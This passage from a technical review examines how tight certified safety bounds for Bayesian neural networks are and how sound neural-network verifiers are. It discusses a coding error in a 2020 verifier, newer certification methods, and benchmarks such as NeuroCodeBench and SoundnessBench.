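If the kink lies inside the interval, the lines can't match the unit everywhere. For $\max(0, x)$ on [−0.2, 0.2], the lowest possible upper line is $0.5x + 0.1$, and $0.5x$ is one possible lower line. The difference between two identical units then has bounds of [−0.1, 0.1], compared with [−0.2, 0.2] from intervals. With the horizontal line at 0 as the lower line, the linear bounds would be no tighter than the intervals. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a method that chooses the lines separately for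 each unit and also works for smooth activations such as tanh.

That method assumes fixed weights. In a BNN, the verifier also has to bound the product of an uncertain weight $v$ and an uncertain hidden value $h$, which is not linear in the two together. Wicker and colleagues used a standard trick from optimisation. If $v$ lies between $v_L$ and $v_U$, and $h$ is at least $h_L$, then $(v - v_L)(h - h_L)$ and $(v_U - v)(h - h_L)$ can't be negative. Multiplying these out gives

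$$v_L h + h_L v - v_L h_L \;\le\; v h \;\le\; v_U h + h_L v - v_U h_L.$$

Both sides are linear in $v$ and $h$, so they fit into the rest of the calculation.

To see the effect, give the two terms in the earlier example uncertain weights, $v_1$ in [0.9, 1.1] and $v_2$ in [−1.1, −0.9]. The output is now $(v_1 + v_2)\,h$, where $h = x + 1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The two upper bounds from the inequality add up to

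$$0.2\,h + 0.8\,(v_1 + v_2) - 0.16,$$

which is at most 0.24. The lower bound works out at −0.24 in the same way.

| | Weights fixed at 1 and −1 | Each weight uncertain by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 | −0.24 to 0.24 |
| Interval propagation | −0.4 to 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.6 |
| Linear propagation | 0 | −0.24 to 0.24 |

If the safe set were [−0.5, 0.5], linear propagation would keep the box with uncertain weights and interval propagation would discard it, even though every network in the box is safe. Linear bounds are not always exact, and they take longer to compute, about five times as long on an aircraft-collision task in the 2020 paper. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) still applies interval propagation to sets of weights, to bound how much a network's loss on a test input can vary within the set.

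### The cubic experiment

Wicker and colleagues drew 50 inputs uniformly from [−4, 4] and added N(0, 5) noise to the cubic. They trained a BNN with 128 hidden units by mean-field variational inference, making ten passes over the data.

For the property with $T$ = [−0.2, 0.2] and $S$ = [−5, 5], the bound rose with more sampled boxes and with larger boxes, and linear propagation always gave a slightly higher bound than interval propagation.

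The value rises with more samples, as the method predicts, because a new box can add to the safe region but never shrink it. However, the coding error would also raise the value with every sample, since each new box tends to widen the merged interval for each weight. The size of the improvement is therefore unreliable, even if its direction is right.

Larger boxes help only up to a point. In the two-weight network, a box that extends 0.5 either side of zero in each dimension has a probability of 0.147, and one that extends 1 either side has a probability of 0.466. At 1.1 the box contains an unsafe network, so the algorithm discards it and its contribution drops to 0. Wicker and colleagues mention this trade-off. Their bound on the cubic was still rising as the boxes grew, so the sizes they tried must have been below the point where too many boxes fail.

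A larger network needs wider boxes. If its 128 units form one layer, the cubic network has 385 weights. A box that extends two standard deviations either side of the posterior mean contains 95.4% of the distribution of each weight, but only about 0.000002% of the joint distribution of all 385. At three standard deviations the box contains 35% of the joint distribution, and at four it contains 98%. Boxes centred on random draws contain less, because some weights in every draw are far from their means. A rough calculation gives a typical probability of less than one in a million at three standard deviations and about 15% at four. To get a useful bound from a few boxes, the verifier must therefore show that the output stays safe even if every weight moves by about four standard deviations at once.

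The paper and its code also seem to differ on box size. In the paper, each side of the box extends by a constant times the weight's variance, but the code that Batten and colleagues reprint uses the standard deviation. With the same constant, the code's interval is ten times wider for a weight with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### Checking the property along the curve

In a second experiment, Wicker and colleagues moved the property along the horizontal axis. They used input intervals with half-widths of 0.1 and 0.25 and output ranges with tolerances of 2 and 6, in all four combinations. They drew each pair of ranges as a rectangle on the plot of the BNN's predictions and coloured it by the lower bound from linear propagation. The bounds were higher where the predictions were flat.

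Some of this pattern comes from the property itself, which requires the function to stay within a rectangle of fixed height. Where the cubic is steep, it changes too much across the rectangle's width to fit. The table shows how far the true curve rises from the centre of an interval to its right-hand end.

| Centre of the interval | Rise with half-width 0.1 | Rise with half-width 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
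| 0 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 3.39 |
| 3 | 2.79 | 7.33 |

Suppose the rectangles are centred on the curve. At x = 3, the true function leaves the rectangle at either width when the tolerance is 2, and at the larger width when the tolerance is 6. In these cases, a BNN that had learned the cubic perfectly would have a probabilistic safety of 0, so a bound of 0 would be exact. At x = 2, with a half-width of 0.1 and a tolerance of 2, the true curve fits, but a sampled network can rise less than 0.75 above it at the right-hand end before leaving the rectangle. The colours alone don't show whether a low bound there means that many sampled networks really leave the rectangle or only that the propagation was loose.

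Wicker and colleagues also write that the bound decreases as the half-width or the tolerance increases, because both changes make the property stricter. This is correct for the half-width, since a network then has to stay safe at more inputs. For the tolerance it contradicts their definition. Every network that stays within 2 of the centre also stays within 6, so

$$P_{\text{safe}}(T, [-2, 2]) \;\le\; P_{\text{safe}}(T, [-6, 6]).$$

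The bound should behave in the same way. If the algorithm uses the same boxes of weights, it keeps at a tolerance of 6 every box that it kept at 2, and may keep more. Only a different random draw could lower the bound. The colours don't explain the remark either, since according to the figure's caption they are lower bounds on the probability that the BNN meets each specification. The remark is most likely a slip, and the bound should fall as the tolerance decreases.

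### Setting the bound beside a sample

On a task with one input and one output, the property is a rectangle, and a sampled network is safe if its curve stays between the top and bottom of the rectangle across its full width. Drawing many networks from the posterior and comparing the fraction that are safe with the certificate gives an independent check on the verifier. With one hidden layer of ReLU units, the check on each sampled network can be exact, because it only needs the curve's values at the ends of the interval and at the kinks.

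If $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.9, the fraction of safe networks in a sample of 500 has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A correct lower bound should not exceed this fraction by much more than that, and how far it falls below the fraction shows how much the method loses through gaps between boxes and loose propagation. Wicker and colleagues made this comparison with 500 samples for image classifiers, but they report only the bounds for the cubic.

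Sampling can also provide a weaker guarantee, one that holds with a chosen level of confidence. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) used sampling in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* to estimate the probability that a BNN's prediction changes somewhere in a region around a test point. By a standard inequality, about 1,060 sampled networks are enough to estimate $P_{\text{safe}}$ to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, and about 2,900 for 99.9999%. These numbers do not depend on how many weights the network has.

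Sampling therefore takes less computation on the cubic task and is nearly as convincing. Wicker and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need a bound with no chance of error. Their method also identifies whole regions of weights in which every network is safe, which a count of safe samples does not. But their argument assumes that the program computes the bound correctly, and the error in the 2020 code was a far larger risk than one chance in a million.

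Sampling reveals an inflated bound only if the true probability is low enough. In the two-weight network, the faulty calculation gave 0.995, while 500 samples would give about 0.948 with a standard error of 0.01, so the error would be obvious. If the true value were 0.999, a faulty bound of 0.995 would look excellent, even if the correct calculation gave only 0.1. On the cubic, a researcher can narrow the tolerance until about half of the sampled curves leave the rectangle. An inflated bound is then much more likely to exceed the fraction that stay inside.

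## How tight are these certificates, and what do they leave unproved?

Larger networks need wider boxes of weights, even if they are just as safe. With $n$ independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends $\lambda$ standard deviations either side of every mean holds a share

$$M = \bigl(2\Phi(\lambda) - 1\bigr)^n$$

of the posterior. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the half-width that one box needs to hold a chosen share:

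$$\lambda = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1 + M^{1/n}}{2}\right).$$

| Network | Weights | Share within 3 standard deviations | Half-width for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-weight example | 2 | 99.5% | 1.9 |
| Cubic task, one layer of 128 units | 385 | 35% | 3.6 |
| Aircraft task, one layer of 512 units | 7,177 | 0.0000004% | 4.3 |
| Any network with a million weights | 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 5.3 |

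The half-width in the last column grows only from 3.6 to 5.3 standard deviations while the number of weights grows 2,600-fold. The main difficulty is that a box includes its corners, where every weight is at its limit and all the errors push the output in the same direction.

Suppose an output is the sum of 128 independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights' deviations mostly cancel, so the sum has a standard deviation of 1.13, and 90% of sampled networks have outputs within 1.9 of the mean. A box that holds 90% of the posterior extends 3.3 standard deviations in each weight, and at its extreme corners the sum is 43 from the mean. To certify 90% with this box, the safe range must therefore be 23 times wider than the range that holds 90% of the outputs. Interval propagation is exact for a sum, so this looseness comes entirely from the shape of the box, and better propagation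 would not reduce it. The looseness grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights.

Adding more boxes of the same size helps little. Batten and colleagues point out that the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

### Aircraft and handwritten digits

After the cubic, Wicker and colleagues applied their 2020 algorithm to collision avoidance. Their BNN takes four numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft and scores nine possible instructions to the pilot. Trained on about five million examples, it chose the right instruction 91% of the time. They then tested four properties, each over chosen boxes of inputs.

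| Property | Bound from intervals | Time | Bound from linear functions | Time | Boxes tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advises a descent | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s | 10,500 |
| Always advises a climb | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s | 9,000 |
| Never advises a descent | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s | 2,000 |
| Never advises a climb | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s | 2,000 |

These values come from the code that merges boxes incorrectly, and Batten and colleagues did not rerun this task. To estimate roughly how large the error could be, suppose 2,000 boxes pass, each extending two standard deviations either side of a random draw. Their correct total probability is below 10⁻¹⁴⁰, but the faulty formula would return about 0.999 because the merged intervals would reach more than five standard deviations from the mean for most weights. The network may still be very safe, since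 a narrow posterior lets much wider boxes pass, but the published bounds are not good evidence of it.

The other test used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The property was that no change of up to $\epsilon$ in each pixel would alter the predicted digit. Wicker and colleagues reported that the bound exceeded 0.9 on more than half of 100 images for a network with two layers of 256 units. With two layers of 512 units, their average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 posterior samples.

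Batten and colleagues corrected the code and reran the MNIST networks. The table gives the average bound, as a percentage, for the 2020 algorithm and two of their own. They trained the last two networks themselves.

| Layers × units | Weights | $\epsilon$ | Fixed boxes (2020) | Growing boxes | Growing boxes with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
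| 1 × 256 | 204,000 | 0.025 | 22.0 | 50.0 | 51.2 |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 26.1 |
| 2 × 1024 | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 × 50 | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| 2 × 150 | 142,000 | 0.001 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.4 |

The 2020 paper claimed certificates for BNNs with millions of weights, but the corrected bound for its largest network is zero. For the network with two layers of 512 units, the corrected bound averages 22%, so the close match with 500 samples probably came from the coding error.

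The perturbations are also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. A perturbation of 0.001 is about a quarter of that, so the certified region contains no other image that such a file could store.

The six networks from the 2020 paper also have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001 per weight, so networks drawn from the same posterior are nearly identical. As a posterior shrinks towards a single network, probabilistic safety approaches either 0 or 1, and the task becomes ordinary verification. Results for the network with one layer of 256 units already look like this, with the bound above 99.9% or below 0.1% on 89.1% of the images it classified correctly.

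### Boxes that grow

The 2020 algorithm uses one box size for every image, and a size that suits one image can be far too large or too small for another. Batten and colleagues let each box find its own size:

1. Draw a setting of the weights and check a small box around it.
2. If the box passes, make it larger by the same step and check again.
3. Stop when a box fails, and keep the last one that passed.

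With the same draws and initial box size, this approach can never give a smaller bound than fixed boxes, because it keeps every box that the fixed-box method would keep. The comparison in the table is also fair because each method was allowed the same number of propagation runs, and the researchers searched for the best box size for the 2020 method.

The other version uses gradients to calculate how the safety margin changes with each weight, then extends the box further in directions that increase the margin or leave it unchanged. If a hidden unit outputs zero, for example, its outgoing weights have no effect, so the box can be long in those dimensions. On one CIFAR10 image, this raised the bound from 36.5% to 97.8%. On MNIST, the average gain over boxes grown without gradients was at most 4.5 percentage points.

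Growing boxes more than doubled the bound for all three one-layer networks but helped much less for two-layer networks. Batten and colleagues also compared the bounds with 50 posterior samples per image and found a gap remained for most networks. They did not include a regression task, so the cubic has no corrected result.

### Bounding the average prediction

*BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2023) avoids the box problem by bounding a different quantity, the mean prediction of a BNN over a region of inputs. For regression with squared error, the mean is the best single prediction, so many users would act on it.

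With one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, there is an exact formula for the mean. If the weights are independent Gaussians, the value entering hidden unit $j$ is Gaussian too, with mean and standard deviation

$$m_j(x) = \mathbb{E}[u_j]\,x + \mathbb{E}[b_j], \qquad r_j(x) = \sqrt{x^2 \operatorname{Var}(u_j) + \operatorname{Var}(b_j)}.$$

The average of a ReLU over a Gaussian has a closed form, which gives

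$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}[c] + \sum_j \mathbb{E}[v_j] \left[ m_j\, \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_j}{r_j}\right) + r_j\, \varphi\!\left(\frac{m_j}{r_j}\right) \right],$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. It remains to find the largest and smallest values for $x$ in the region. BNN-DP does this with linear upper and lower bounds. For deeper networks it works backwards from the output, one layer at a time, averaging over that layer's weights and bounding the result by linear functions. It accounts for the whole Gaussian distribution, including the tails.

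In the sum of 128 weights, the spread of the weights does not change the mean, while a 90% box allowed the output to move by 43. This difference explains most of the advantage of BNN-DP over an earlier method by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's distribution at a fixed number of standard deviations and then considers the worst combination. For a network with two layers of 48 units, cutting at three standard deviations keeps only about 0.1% of the posterior, so those bounds are not guaranteed to hold for the full BNN.

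Adams and colleagues compared the methods on a noisy sine wave with two inputs and on Kin8nm, an eight-input regression dataset about a robot arm. The table shows the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the mean, averaged over 100 test points, where a smaller distance is better.

| Layers × units | Half-width of the input region | Sine, BNN-DP | Sine, cut at 3 | Kin8nm, BNN-DP | Kin8nm, cut at 3 |
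|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.8 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 2.5 | 0.041 | 6.0 |
| 2 × 64 | 0.001 | 0.109 | 101.1 | 0.070 | 10.8 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.376 | 92.1 | 0.968 | 2,715.9 |
| 3 × 64 | 0.0005 | 0.477 | 74.8 | 0.348 | 59,304.6 |
| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 14.180 | 2,882.3 | 69.488 | 21,877,545.4 |

BNN-DP's bounds stay tight for one-layer networks of any width, but they are too loose to be useful for a network with three layers of 256 units, even though the input region is 20 times narrower. The bounds for that network are 14 apart, while an unscaled sine wave spans only 2 from trough to peak.

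The earlier method may not have performed as well as it could here. On Kin8nm with three layers of 256 units, its bounds were about 3.4 million apart when cutting at five standard deviations and 21.9 million apart when cutting at three. The wider cut includes every network in the narrower one, so its best possible bounds cannot be closer together. The optimisation must have stopped well short of the best bounds.

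A certificate for the mean can hold even when the posterior's predictions disagree dangerously. If half the posterior predicts −10 and the other half predicts 10, the mean is 0, which is inside a safe range of [−5, 5]. Probabilistic safety is 0, however, because neither prediction is in that range.

### Certifying a sequence of predictions

Some controllers feed a BNN's prediction back into it as the next input, so errors can accumulate. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) bounds the probability that a simulated object reaches a goal without hitting an obstacle. The object's state has two position coordinates and two velocity coordinates. A BNN with one layer of 50 units learns how the state changes after each action.

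The algorithm works backwards from the goal:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells, and give each cell in the goal a probability of 1.
2. For every other safe cell, use boxes of weights to bound the probability that the next state lands in cells with a value of at least $v$.
3. Multiply this probability by $v$ and by an allowance for noise. The result is the cell's value one step earlier.
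4. Repeat for up to 50 steps.

Allowing for noise multiplies the bound by 0.99 per dimension, or about 0.96 per step. A state ten steps from the goal therefore cannot get a bound above 0.67, even if every network in the posterior predicts perfectly.

On the hardest course, with five interleaved triangles as obstacles, the original controller succeeded in 81.5% of simulated runs, but the average bound over all states was only 0.189. When Wicker and colleagues instead chose each action to maximise the bound, the average bound rose to 0.710 and all the simulated runs succeeded. Certification took about six hours on 90 processor cores. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so certifying a robot with many joints this way would take far too much computation.

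The calculation also draws new weights from the posterior at every step, although the real object follows one fixed law. If each network makes a constant error per step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across networks, and the errors add up, then using one network for 25 steps gives a standard deviation of 0.25. Drawing new weights at each step gives only 0.05, because the errors partly cancel. The certificate could therefore be too optimistic about steady drift.

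### How large a network can be

Among these MNIST results, the largest fully Bayesian network with a non-zero corrected bound on probabilistic safety has about 670,000 weights. Its average bound is 26.1%, for pixel changes of 0.001. BNN-DP certified predicted classes on MNIST for a network with about 407,000 weights. Neither count is a general limit, because both depend heavily on the property, the input region and the width of the posterior.

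Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, bound the probability that a network with fixed weights is safe when its input is random. Their algorithm splits the problem according to whether the input to a ReLU is negative, bounds the probability of each part, and keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough to give an answer. They prove that it always reaches an answer for ReLU networks. The proof does not carry over directly to a BNN, because even when the sign of every ReLU's input is known and the output is linear in the network's input, the output still contains products of weights from different layers.

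Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, study networks that compress an input into a short list of random numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. They choose a box that holds most of the probability for those numbers and bound the error inside it. This is much easier than boxing every weight. With 32 numbers, for example, a 90% box needs a half-width of only 2.9 standard deviations.

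### A certified posterior can still be wrong

Every certificate here applies to the fitted posterior. In an earlier example, a ReLU network's exact posterior at x = 6 was centred on 160 with a standard deviation of 20, while the true value of the cubic was 216. Suppose the safe range is 140 to 180. The exact posterior then has a probabilistic safety of 68% at this input, and an overconfident approximation with the same centre and a standard deviation of 5 has a probabilistic safety of 99.99%. The approximation gets the better certificate even though its error bar is worse and the true value is unsafe.

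The control experiments showed a similar effect. Wicker and colleagues fitted the model with HMC and with variational inference, and epistemic uncertainty was five to ten times lower with variational inference than with HMC.

| | Simulated success | Average bound |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller, HMC | 0.789 | 0.212 |
| Original controller, variational inference | 0.832 | 0.399 |
| Controller chosen for safety, HMC | 0.94 | 0.789 |
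| Controller chosen for safety, variational inference | 1.00 | 0.762 |

With the original controllers, variational inference gave a bound 1.88 times higher, although its success rate was only slightly higher. The paper attributes the higher bound to variational inference's lower uncertainty, but the controllers also differed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Choosing actions for safety removed the advantage.

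Low bounds can mislead too, because they may reflect too few posterior samples rather than a less safe model. In another control experiment, the average bound fell from 0.811 with one hidden layer to 0.621 with three. Taking more samples from the posterior raised the three-layer bound to 0.867, with no change to the network.

An upper bound helps resolve this, and Wicker and colleagues added one in their 2023 work on adversarial robustness. In the two-weight network, every setting with both weights between 1 and 3 is unsafe, except the corner where both equal 1. This box has probability 0.025, so probabilistic safety is at most 0.975. The five safe boxes gave a lower bound of 0.904, and the true value of 0.948 lies between the two bounds. If both bounds are low, the network is unsafe, but if they are far apart, its safety remains unresolved.

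### Is a guaranteed bound worth more than a large sample?

Wicker and colleagues object to sampling because of its small chance of error. Suppose someone draws $n$ networks, verifies each one over the whole input region, and finds them all safe. With a probability of error of at most $\delta$,

$$P_{\text{safe}} \ge \delta^{1/n}.$$

The first aircraft property used 10,500 boxes. If 10,500 sampled networks all passed instead, this formula would give a bound of 0.9987 with a one-in-a-million chance of error. A bound of 0.9999 at the same confidence would take about 138,000 networks. Checking a single network is easier than checking a box because its weights are fixed values rather than intervals.

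A stronger objection to sampling is that a controller may need a separate bound for each of a million cells, and the chances of error add up. But the number of samples needed per cell grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance of error per cell. Reducing $\delta$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ doubles the number of samples, which is a significant but manageable increase.

Boxes have a clearer advantage if a system keeps drawing new networks while it runs. The system can draw only from the certified boxes, so every network it uses is safe on the region without further checks. If the system instead uses a fixed set of stored networks, such as HMC samples or an ensemble, it can get the same certainty by checking each one in advance with an ordinary verifier and discarding those that fail.

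## What do polynomial tasks test in verifiers of ordinary networks?

Verifiers can contain coding errors, and no one published the one in the 2020 BNN verifier for four years. When a network's weights are fixed, researchers can check a verifier for such errors by running it on properties whose correct verdicts they already know. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) provides 912 of these tests, 96 of them built from a polynomial.

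NeuroCodeBench 2.0 is a benchmark collection for software verifiers, which are general tools that try to prove that a C program never reaches an error on any input. Most neural network verifiers treat a network as a formula over real numbers, whereas a software verifier analyses the code that runs, including its rounding.

### A quartic with known verdicts

The polynomial is

$$g(x) = 0.125x^4 - 0.25x^3 - 0.75x^2 + x + 0.5.$$

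The polynomial has two dips and a hump between −2 and 3, where its values stay between about −1.2 and 0.8. Manino and colleagues sampled it without noise at 100 evenly spaced points in this range and trained 16 ReLU networks on the samples. The networks have one to four hidden layers of 4 to 1,024 units. Those with more than one hidden layer have at most 256 units in total. The network with a single layer of 1,024 units has 3,073 weights.

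For each trained network $f$, they built six properties:

1. Run the network on every 32-bit floating-point number from −2 to 3, about 2.15 billion of them, and find the input where it is furthest from $g$.
2. Take an interval of width 0.1 around that input.
3. Replace the quartic on the interval with a straight line $\hat g$, and compute the largest gap, $\epsilon^* = \max |f(x) - \hat g(x)|$.
4. Write the property $|f(x) - \hat g(x)| \le \epsilon$ for six tolerances, each twice the one before, with three below $\epsilon^*$ and three above.

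Using a straight line makes little difference, because the tangent at the centre of such an interval stays within 0.01 of the quartic. If $\epsilon^*$ were 0.03, the tolerances could be 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. The network would then violate the properties with the three smallest tolerances and satisfy the other three. Over 16 networks, this gives 48 unsafe cases and 48 safe ones, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

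### Results by tool

Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time per test. All of the researchers work on ESBMC, one of the eight, but they did not change it for the study.

| Tool | Correct, polynomial networks (of 96) | Correct, all tests (of 912) | Unsafe called safe | Safe called unsafe | Timeouts | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
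| CBMC | 45 | 371 | 0 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 6 | 162 | 0 | 0 | 539 | 211 |
| Pinaka | 0 | 115 | 0 | 82 | 243 | 472 |
| PeSCo | 0 | 49 | 10 | 0 | 482 | 371 |
| CPAChecker | 0 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 292 | 583 |
| UAutomizer | 0 | 36 | 0 | 12 | 754 | 110 |
| 2LS | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 894 |
| DIVINE | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 390 | 513 |

The last five columns cover all 912 tests. CBMC returns an error code when it runs out of time, so its timeouts are counted under other failures.

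No tool gave a wrong verdict on the polynomial networks, but six tools solved none of the cases. ESBMC solved the six simplest and timed out on the other 90. Manino and colleagues expected cases with tolerances close to $\epsilon^*$ to be the hardest. For ESBMC, the unsafe cases were easier instead, but six solved cases are too few to establish a pattern.

These are poor results on an easy problem. If the interval lies above x = 2, it contains only about 420,000 floating-point numbers. Running the 3,073-weight network on all of them requires roughly a billion multiplications and takes seconds. Over the real numbers, a network with one hidden layer needs checking only at its kinks and at the ends of the interval. ESBMC instead translates the program into a large logical formula and searches for a solution. Some failures have even less to do with neural networks. For instance, CPAChecker stops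 with an error at a standard C command that fills memory with zeros.

### Why a known verdict matters

The dangerous error for a verifier is to report that an unsafe network is safe, because someone may then use the network. If the verifier stops without an answer, the user at least knows that the question is still open. If it reports a violation that doesn't exist, the user can often discover this by running the network on the reported input.

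The scoring of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, only partly reflects this. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct verdict earns 10 points, giving up earns none and a wrong verdict loses 150. A guess therefore raises the expected score only if it is more than 93.75% likely to be right. But the organisers usually don't know the right verdict, so when tools disagree, "safe" counts as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample, an input that breaks the property.

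SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation. It can answer "safe" when all the outputs it has found satisfy the property, which doesn't prove that the property always holds. On one set of 21 tasks with image-generating networks, it got credit for nine "safe" verdicts, while no other tool got credit for more than eight. It also lost 300 points for two wrong verdicts on the same tasks.

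The history of ESBMC is a stronger example. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of the tool on their tests:

| Version | Correct verdicts | Unsafe called safe | Safe called unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

In the 2022 version of ESBMC, 40% of "safe" verdicts were false because of a faulty implementation of one proof method. The developers discovered the fault only after the release of the first NeuroCodeBench. Someone who could only count definite verdicts would have concluded that ESBMC improved enormously in 2022 and then became much worse in 2024.

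### When a proof over real numbers fails

Computers usually store a network's numbers in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits, and round the result of every operation. A property proved for the network's formula over real numbers may therefore not hold for the program that runs it.

Manino and colleagues give an example with the SoftSign activation, $x/(1 + |x|)$, which never decreases as $x$ grows. At $x = 15$, both exact and 32-bit arithmetic give 15/16 = 0.9375. The table shows the calculation for an input three floating-point steps higher.

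| | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 15.00000286 | 15.00000286 |
| $1 + x$ | 16.00000286 | 16.00000381 |
| $x/(1 + x)$ | 0.93750001 | 0.93749994 |

Above 16, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000019 apart, so the computer has to round the denominator. Here it rounds up, and the output falls even though the input rose. A verifier that uses real arithmetic would prove that the output can't fall.

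Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such rounding errors to attack a complete verifier. They dimmed an image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, used the verifier to find the nearby image closest to being misclassified, and then made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel. This produced images that the network misclassified when run, although the verifier had ruled out any such images. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so each needed its own search.

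How much this matters depends on who controls the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code other researchers had formally verified. On three normally trained image classifiers, it issued false certificates only for total input changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual perturbation sizes, a search found no false certificate for any test image. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. These changes nearly cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Murray's certifier, which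 adds a bound on the rounding error to the check, rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted.

The quartic tests barely test how a verifier handles floating-point rounding, even though Manino and colleagues set the verdicts by running real floating-point code. Rounding in such small networks changes the output by perhaps a millionth. Successive tolerances differ by a factor of two, so a verifier that ignored rounding would reach the same 96 verdicts unless a tolerance lies almost exactly at $\epsilon^*$. Rounding did matter in another part of the collection, where Manino and colleagues translated VNN-COMP tasks into C and reran the published counterexamples. For two of 208 unsafe properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

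Rounding also complicates scoring in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses by up to 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that reported "safe".

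### Planted counterexamples

Many verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples and start the slower proof only if they find none. On the quartic, the smallest tolerance is less than a quarter of the largest gap, so a few random inputs may well reveal the violation. If they do, the verifier gets the right answer without using its proof method.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made the counterexamples hard to find:

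1. Pick a random input with a random label, and a box of allowed changes around it.
2. Pick a random point near the edge of the box and assign it the wrong label.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point by a small margin, and the right label at every other point that a repeated search for errors turns up.
4. Discard the case if a much stronger search, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, or a second type of attack finds any counterexample.

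This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. Zhou and colleagues mixed in 260 ordinary cases so that developers could not assume that every case was unsafe. The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) no longer had this protection, because every case was unsafe and this was mentioned in the public description.

The benchmark exposed false "safe" verdicts from three verifiers. On one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small patches of an image with their averages, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all nine unsafe cases as safe in one of their two modes. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which treated neighbouring patches as non-overlapping and gave wrong bounds without warning when they overlapped. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the error, since they shared it.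 The developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of a third verifier, Marabou, gave false "safe" verdicts on a network with tanh units and on two vision transformers. That version had also reported every case in a transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023 as verified, and no other tool could find a counterexample.

Tests with hidden counterexamples still miss subtle bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately shrank the bounds in two verifiers, and no false verdict appeared until the bounds were 26% to 50% too tight, depending on the network. A bug that made every bound 10% too tight would have gone undetected. The method also supplies a known correct verdict only for unsafe cases.

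Manino and colleagues generated logical formulas that they knew to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and encoded each one as a ReLU network that is unsafe exactly when the formula is satisfiable. This gave them both safe and unsafe networks with known answers. All ten of PeSCo's false "safe" verdicts were on these networks. CBMC made no mistakes on the quartic, but it got 41 of these 96 networks right and reported nonexistent violations in another 24. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 similar networks, and its organisers plan to explore using known answers in the scoring.

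### What one input leaves out

The scan that makes the quartic verdicts certain is feasible only because there is one input. Two inputs over the same range would give about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ combinations, which would take almost 150 years to check at a billion per second. Having one input also makes the verifier's work unusually easy, because it can split the interval until even interval propagation gives tight bounds. With hundreds of inputs, the verifier has to account for how their effects combine.

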